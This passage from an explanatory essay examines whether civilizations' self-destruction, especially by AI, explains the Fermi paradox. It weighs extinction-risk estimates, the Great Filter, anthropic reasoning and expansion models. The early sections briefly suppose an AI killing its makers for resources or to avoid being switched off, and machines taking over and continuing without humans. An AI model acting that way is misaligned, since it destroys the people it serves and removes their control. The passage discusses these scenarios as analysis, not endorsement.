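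The silence therefore doesn't support the figure of 100 to 200 years, which comes entirely from the argument about timing. That argument looks right for Earth so far, since AI is advancing much faster than space settlement. But Garrett describes ways a superintelligence could destroy a civilization without explaining why it almost always would. He may also overrate the protection that other planets give. Settlements around one star are only minutes or hours apart by radio, so a superintelligence that could destroy one of them might well reach the rest. AI would then have more time to destroy a civilization, but some civilizations would already have spread to other planets and become easier to detect.

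### Would the AI itself be visible?

An AI that killed its makers could survive them. Garrett himself notes that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the Galaxy despite the long journeys. The catastrophe would then replace a quiet, short-lived civilization with one that might last much longer and travel farther, which would make the silence even harder to explain.

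One reply is that the AI would perish along with its makers. A nuclear war started by AI would destroy the power stations and factories that the AI needed, and Garrett's conclusion refers to the demise of both the biological and the machine civilization. But this reply works only if the AI can cause a catastrophe but cannot yet maintain itself. It also makes AI a new trigger for the older causes, so the doubts about whether a war or a plague would kill everyone still apply.

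Another reply is that the AI does not try to expand. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that machines might not be subject to the evolutionary pressures that make living things spread. The LessWrong post *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* objects that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators is unlikely to lose all interest in expansion afterwards. This objection is strong if the AI killed them for resources, since other planets and stars offer more, but weaker if it killed them by accident or only to avoid being switched off.

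The astrophysicist Sergey Popov gave a different reason in May 2026. According to Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), Popov argues that civilizations will hand over more and more of their largest decisions to AI as they become too complex to run themselves. A rational AI would see no point in expanding across the Galaxy for prestige or romance or, in Universe Today's account, conquest. Popov's civilizations stay at home rather than destroy themselves, so his argument is a rival to the self-destruction hypothesis, much like von Hoerner's sober and stable societies.

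Ivliev, an independent researcher, accepts that a rational AI would not want an empire but thinks it would want backups, because a civilization confined to one star can lose everything in a single disaster. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what a large power station generates in half a day. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to visit every star system within 100 light-years. If the probes then built a few more from local materials, they could spread across the Galaxy in about ten million years.

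Ivliev expresses the choice of whether to send backup probes as an inequality. If p is the chance of a disaster that would wipe out a civilization without backups, V is the value it places on its own survival, and c is the cost of the probes, then backups are worthwhile when p × V > c. Because c is tiny, almost any civilization that cares about its future should send some. The inequality leaves out the risk that the probes become dangerous, for instance by copying themselves without limit. Ivliev answers that a careful AI would restrict copying, and that only a few civilizations need to take the risk.

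Such an expansion would be hard to see, since small probes that are dormant most of the time give off little heat. This could explain why, as Ellery notes, infrared surveys have found no stars enclosed by energy collectors. But Ivliev argues that over billions of years even such probes should have reached the Solar System. He concludes that probably no old, stable civilization near enough to reach us ever developed self-sustaining industry in space, a stage he puts roughly 50 to 200 years away for humanity. Self-destruction could explain why others did not reach it, but so could the rarity of intelligent life.

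His conclusion depends on there being no probes here, which nobody has checked thoroughly. Ellery thinks traces of mining on asteroids would be hard to tell apart from the effects of natural processes. He suggests looking on the Moon instead, where a probe's nuclear reactors might have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. Until someone searches there, quiet expansion remains a possible answer to the objection that we would see an AI that had killed its makers.

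### Estimates of human extinction risk

No one has estimated these risks for any civilization but our own. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. His term covers extinction, a collapse with no recovery, and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He put the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from nuclear war at one in a thousand.

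Forecasters asked specifically about extinction tend to give lower figures. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarizes a 2022 tournament in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of prediction, put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes that the main tournament did not ask about extinction from engineered pathogens. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022) combined separate predictions into a 1.9% chance of extinction or near-extinction this century, with AI at least five times as likely to be the cause as everything else together.

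The table shows what would follow if each of these risks stayed constant, taking the forecasts made in 2022 as covering 78 years.

| Estimate | Risk | Average lifetime (years) | Share surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all causes | 1 in 6 per century | 550 | 16% |
| Ord, AI only | 1 in 10 per century | 950 | 35% |
| Ord, engineered pandemics only | 1 in 30 per century | 2,900 | 71% |
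| Ord, nuclear war only | 1 in 1,000 per century | 100,000 | 99% |
| Tournament experts, all causes | 6% by 2100 | 1,300 | 45% |
| Tournament superforecasters, all causes | 1% by 2100 | 7,800 | 88% |
| *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, all causes | 1.9% by 2100 | 4,100 | 78% |

Nuclear war inspired the hypothesis, but on Ord's figures it adds almost nothing to the risk of self-destruction. AI adds the most, but it is also the least certain to leave a civilization undetectable. Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI includes futures in which machines take over and continue without us, and an astronomer elsewhere might well detect those machines.

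In newer forecasts, the risk from AI depends heavily on how fast it progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts in May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing one by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%. A catastrophe of that size could leave almost nine-tenths of humanity alive, so these figures are not estimates of extinction risk.

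Individual opinions vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people who give such figures mean extinction, while others mean a collapse of civilization or a loss of human control.

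Garrett's version of the hypothesis needs a figure near the top of that range. At Ord's rate, 69% of civilizations would survive the 200 years that Garrett allows them. For only one in a thousand to survive that long, the risk would have to be about 97% per century.

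## The Great Filter and the problem of exceptions

At almost any of these rates of risk, a few civilizations would live long enough to settle other stars. Whether the self-destruction hypothesis can allow for them depends on how many civilizations arise and on what a survivor does next. In *The Great Filter* (1998), the American economist Robin Hanson described the path from dead matter to a settled universe as nine steps:

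1. a suitable star system
2. a molecule that copies itself, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
9. an explosion of colonies across space

Multiplying the chances of the separate steps gives the chance that a star system completes them all. Hanson counts about a billion trillion stars (10²¹) in the part of the universe whose past we can see. He expects colonists to rebuild whatever they reach, which would make their stars look unnatural, but no star we see looks that way. The chance of completing every step should therefore be no more than about one in 10²¹. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes this chance so small. An early filter lies in the steps that humanity has already passed, and a late filter lies between steps 8 and 9. Self-destruction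 is a late filter, but so is a permanent decision not to colonize other star systems.

Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological disaster. Even then, the other steps would have to account for a factor of 10¹⁵. If colonists cannot cross between galaxies, the filter only has to account for the 200 billion stars in our own galaxy, and a survival rate of one in a million would cover about half of that filter in powers of ten.

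Hanson put most of the filter in the past, but he pointed out in *Beware Future Filters* (2010) that even a small future share would be bad. If a tenth of the filter, again measured in powers of ten, lies ahead, our chance of starting a wave of colonies is below 1%.

### Why life on Mars could be bad news

In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that space probes would find Mars sterile. If life began independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have begun millions of times across the Galaxy. Something after the origin of life would then have to explain why we detect no other civilizations, and it might still be ahead of us.

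Bayes' rule shows how strong this inference is. The table lists invented prior probabilities for where the filter lies and, for each case, the chance that a thorough search of Mars finds microbes of independent origin.

| Location of the filter | Before the search | Chance of finding microbes | If microbes are found | If none are found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 60% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 65% |
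| A later step, before humans | 30% | 20% | 74% | 26% |
| Ahead of us | 10% | 20% | 25% | 9% |

Finding microbes raises the probability of a late filter from 10% to 25%, while finding none lowers it only to 9%. If microbes are found, most of the probability moves to the later steps of evolution. Fossils of complex animals would be much worse news, because they would make most of those steps look easy too.

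The inference depends on the first row, because someone already sure that life starts easily would give a late filter a probability of 25% both before and after the search. It also requires that the microbes arose separately. If meteorites carried them from one planet to the other, Hanson notes, we would know little more than before. Finally, the table assumes that a filter exists. Civilizations may instead be common but overlooked, and discovering microbes would make that possibility more likely too, leaving less probability for a late filter.

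### How many exceptions the silence allows

Explanations like self-destruction must cover nearly every civilization, since a few exceptions would be visible. The astrophysicist Michael Hart raised this objection in 1975, as did the astronomer and novelist David Brin in 1983, and it is now the standard one. Jason Wright and colleagues later called the mistake of assuming universal behaviour the "monocultural fallacy", as Kipping (2026) notes in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. This non-exclusivity objection also applies to the idea that everyone is hiding from us. According to Crawford, Brin nevertheless preferred a version of that idea, in which the others leave us alone as if we were in a nursery.

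Suppose that n civilizations arise and that each independently escapes destruction with probability e. The chance that none escapes is (1 − e)ⁿ. For large n, silence is as likely as not when e is about 0.69/n.

| Civilizations (n) | Escape probability (e) for an even chance of silence | Chance of silence if e is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.69% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.069% | 0.004% |
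| 1 million | 7 in 10 million | Practically zero |
| 1 billion | 7 in 10 billion | Practically zero |

If only ten civilizations had ever arisen, an ordinary level of danger would be enough to explain why none survived. But most writers who propose self-destruction assume far more. At Sagan's rate of one new civilization every ten years, the Galaxy would have produced a billion in ten billion years, and his few percent of survivors would number tens of millions. Even one every 5,000 years would add up to a million in five billion years.

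Like the average lifetime, e can depend mainly on a small group of safer civilizations. If every civilization faced the risk Ord estimates for humanity, one in six per century, the surviving share would take about 11,600 years to fall to 7 in 10 billion. But if one civilization in a thousand faced a risk of only one in a thousand per century, then out of a billion civilizations, about 890,000 of these safer ones would still be alive after 11,600 years.

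One exception could be enough to undermine the hypothesis, because a civilization that survives can spread. Bostrom estimates that self-copying probes would cover the Galaxy in a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, and in about twenty million at a hundredth. A civilization with a head start of billions of years could choose to stay at home for 50,000 years before expanding and still have reached us long ago. Once it occupies many stars, a disaster at one of them no longer ends it, because neighbouring settlements can resettle the place, as Hanson argues.

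Von Hoerner came to doubt his own answer for the same reason. In an interview with the magazine Cosmic Search (1979), he estimated that the Galaxy has a billion habitable planets, any of which could have started a wave of colonization four billion years ago. He still thought that civilizations might either blow themselves up or survive by stagnating, but he could not see why survivors must all stagnate "without an exception or two in a billion of cases".

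His doubt applies equally to self-destruction. If an average of two in a billion civilizations escape it, the chance that none do is 14%, and if the average is ten, the chance is about one in 22,000.

### A discovery that nobody survives

The calculation assumes that each civilization's escape is independent of the others, and the best reply to the objection is that this may be false. Bostrom suggests that there may be a technology that virtually every advanced civilization discovers and that almost always destroys its discoverer. Physics is the same everywhere, so they would all face the same danger. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions could not destroy civilizations this consistently, because some would be lucky enough to avoid them.

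Let q be the probability that such a technology exists. If it spares nobody, the chance of silence becomes

q + (1 − q) × (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is now the chance of escaping all other dangers. If q is 10%, silence has a probability of at least 10%, whether ten civilizations arise or a billion. A shared cause therefore makes the objection much weaker than the table suggests.

But the reply assumes a great deal about the technology. Every civilization must discover it before settling other stars, regardless of the order of its other discoveries. Governments must be unable to ban it, and no group can be cautious or isolated enough to survive it. With a billion civilizations, about ten would escape destruction even if the exception rate were only one in a hundred million.

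Nuclear weapons do not meet this standard, since humanity has had them for 81 years. An accident that gives no warning would come closer, and Hanson and Bostrom both mention physics experiments that might destroy a planet. However, cosmic rays already produce more energetic collisions than any human accelerator without destroying the planets they strike. Nobody has identified a technology that fits, so the reply shows that a universal cause is possible but gives little reason to think one exists.

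### Slow, patchy or hidden expansion

Another reply is that some civilizations do escape, but we would not notice them. Kipping reviews several versions, in which probes have a limited range, settlers control their population, or expansion leaves large gaps. The gaps appear if settlers can reach only nearby stars and some colonies never send out ships. Branches of the expansion then die out, and the Earth could lie in a region that no settlers reached.

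This could raise the permitted number of exceptions considerably. If each escaping civilization settles a random 1% of the Galaxy and is invisible from outside, it would take 69 of them to give an even chance that one had reached us. For a billion civilizations, the permitted escape probability would be 100 times higher than in the table, but still only about 7 in 100 million.

Kipping objects that a model with enough extra assumptions can explain almost any observation. He also thinks gaps are less likely if machines do the travelling, because machines don't need habitable planets. According to Ivliev, Sagan and the astronomer William Newman argued that advanced civilizations would avoid self-copying probes as too dangerous, but this explanation requires every civilization to be equally careful. Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilizations build probes that hunt other probes.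 Kipping cites later work by Duncan Forgan, who found that such predators generally do little to reduce the number of probes.

Hanson objects on evolutionary grounds that where colonies differ, those that keep expanding will come to outnumber those that stop, and that preventing this would take central control over the whole society. A universal loss of ambition is therefore hard to believe. The objection is weaker against expansion that continues in a form too small and dim for our telescopes, like Ivliev's dormant probes. If either explanation is correct, it also leaves less for self-destruction to explain.

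### Exceptions in other galaxies

If colonists can cross between galaxies, exceptions in nearby galaxies matter too. In Kipping's model, every galaxy has the same small chance per billion years of producing an "infection", his word for anything that spreads through space and leaves no room for observers like us. The infection expands as a sphere at a fixed speed, though the expansion of the universe effectively slows it.

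The model then counts the infections that started early enough and close enough to reach a given galaxy by now. If the expected number is X, the chance that the galaxy is still untouched is exp(−X). This chance is one half when X is 0.69, the same number as in the calculation for our own Galaxy.

| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Sources that would fill half the universe |
|---|---|---|
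| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| Almost light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

In the middle row, if every galaxy had produced a billion civilizations, self-destruction would have to stop all but about one in 10¹⁵ of them. Even if each galaxy had produced only one, it would have to stop all but one in a million.

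Kipping concedes a weakness in this argument. If infections prevent observers from arising, every observer must live in an untouched region, even if 99.9% of the universe is infected. The fact that nobody has colonized the Earth is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The same weakness affects the calculation for our Galaxy.

Observations of other galaxies are not subject to this problem in the same way. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found no civilization using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight. If colonists travelled at a tenth of light speed and visibly changed the galaxies they took, we would see the changes long before they arrived. Colonists travelling at almost light speed would arrive soon after the first sign of them, so we can learn much less about them by looking at other galaxies.

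### The possibility that we are alone

The objection is weak if hardly any civilizations arise, but then self-destruction is not needed to explain the silence. Sandberg and colleagues argue that civilizations are quite likely to be that rare, and that the Fermi paradox comes from treating guesses as known numbers.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the mistake of using single estimates for uncertain factors. Its example multiplies nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But drawing each factor at random from its range left 21% of simulated galaxies empty. The average was still 100 civilizations because a few very crowded galaxies raised it.

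They then treated the Drake equation in the same way. Drawing each factor at random from published estimates gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. With their own ranges, these chances rose to 52% and 38%. The widest range was for the rate at which life originates, which they gave a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten because nobody knows how life starts or how much suitable material it needs. Under these ranges, the average number of civilizations in the Galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32.

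The next step was to update these figures on different readings of the silence.

| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signal from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in the survey | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement has ever spread to our region | 99.6% | 85% |

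Failed radio searches hardly change the result, but the absence of settlers changes it a great deal. Even in the last row, the median lifetime of a civilization, L, stays at about a million years, while the median fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of about 10³⁷. The evidence mainly changes the estimate of whichever factor was most uncertain beforehand, which for Sandberg and colleagues is the origin of life. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon die out.

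This is a strong argument against inferring doom from the silence, but it depends on the ranges they chose. By their own account, the conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the past steps were less than about seven powers of ten, or if we were radically unsure whether civilizations ever become detectable. Discovering that life arose independently on Mars would rule out most of the extreme values for the past steps.

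### Whether intelligence is improbable

The physicist Brandon Carter made a separate argument for an early filter in 1983. He noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that we live in one of the rare places where it evolved in time. The path to humans would then include at least one "hard step", a change that was unlikely to occur before the Sun died.

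Hanson illustrates hard steps with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where the burglar opens all five, the three hardest take on average between 0.20 and 0.24 hours each. Hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly through the Earth's history, even if some are much harder than others. The major changes in the fossil record roughly fit this pattern.

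*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there were no hard steps. It examines five usual candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, but that need not mean it was improbable. The first organisms to make the change may have taken all the available room and shut out later attempts. Other lineages may also have made the same change and left no trace.

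One example is the amoeba *Paulinella*, which took in photosynthetic bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago and turned them into parts of its own cell. Biologists had widely thought that only the ancestors of algae and plants had done this. Scientists know of just three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If such a small group had died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that this had happened twice.

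Mills and colleagues suggest that oxygen may explain Carter's coincidence. Humans need more than half of the present oxygen level, which the atmosphere has reliably held for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. We may have appeared late because the planet took that long to become habitable for us.

Mills and colleagues say that they have not disproved Carter's model, but they make it plausible that the steps were likely, which is some reason to take a late filter more seriously. Their alternative does not show how often life starts, so it does little to narrow the range that Sandberg and colleagues use. It is also unclear how many planets have the size and composition to build up oxygen as the Earth did.

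### Self-indication and late filters

In *SIA doomsday*, Katja Grace (2010) argued for a late filter from a different premise, the self-indication assumption. This is the principle that your existence is a reason to give more weight to possible worlds with more observers like you. Suppose that in one possible galaxy a single civilization reaches our stage, and in another a million do but almost all of them then perish. Someone who gives the second galaxy a prior probability of one in a thousand must weight it a million times more heavily than the first, and ends up 99.9% sure of living there. The silence rules out galaxies where most of the million expand, which leaves those with a late filter.

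The same principle would count heavily against the scenarios in Sandberg and colleagues' estimates where life originates very rarely. In *Very Bad News*, Hanson accepted Grace's argument and raised his estimate of the danger to humanity. According to *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, the argument should increase our concern only about disasters that could act as a filter, which would exclude an AI that went on to colonize the Galaxy.

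The conclusion depends on a disputed principle. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compares three principles, at most one of which can be correct. Two reliably imply that people underestimate the risk of extinction, while the third, the self-sampling assumption, gives different results in some cases. *SIA won't doom you*, whose author had at first accepted the argument, objects that the argument ignores time, although we know roughly the Galaxy's age. In a galaxy where civilizations were only beginning to appear, silence would not be evidence of a late filter.

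*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that one surviving civilization that filled a galaxy with computers could simulate more people in our position than ever lived in all the civilizations that perished. The self-indication assumption would then favour worlds in which some civilization survives and we are part of a simulation.

Kipping combines self-indication with silence and gets a different result from Grace's. In his model, a higher rate of infections goes with more civilizations but leaves less room for new ones. The number of observers is greatest when 63% of the universe is full, so other civilizations may exist and not have reached us yet. However, Kipping assumes a fixed ratio between civilizations and infections, and a late filter would change that ratio. If the ratio can vary, self-indication again favours worlds with many civilizations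 and very few infections.
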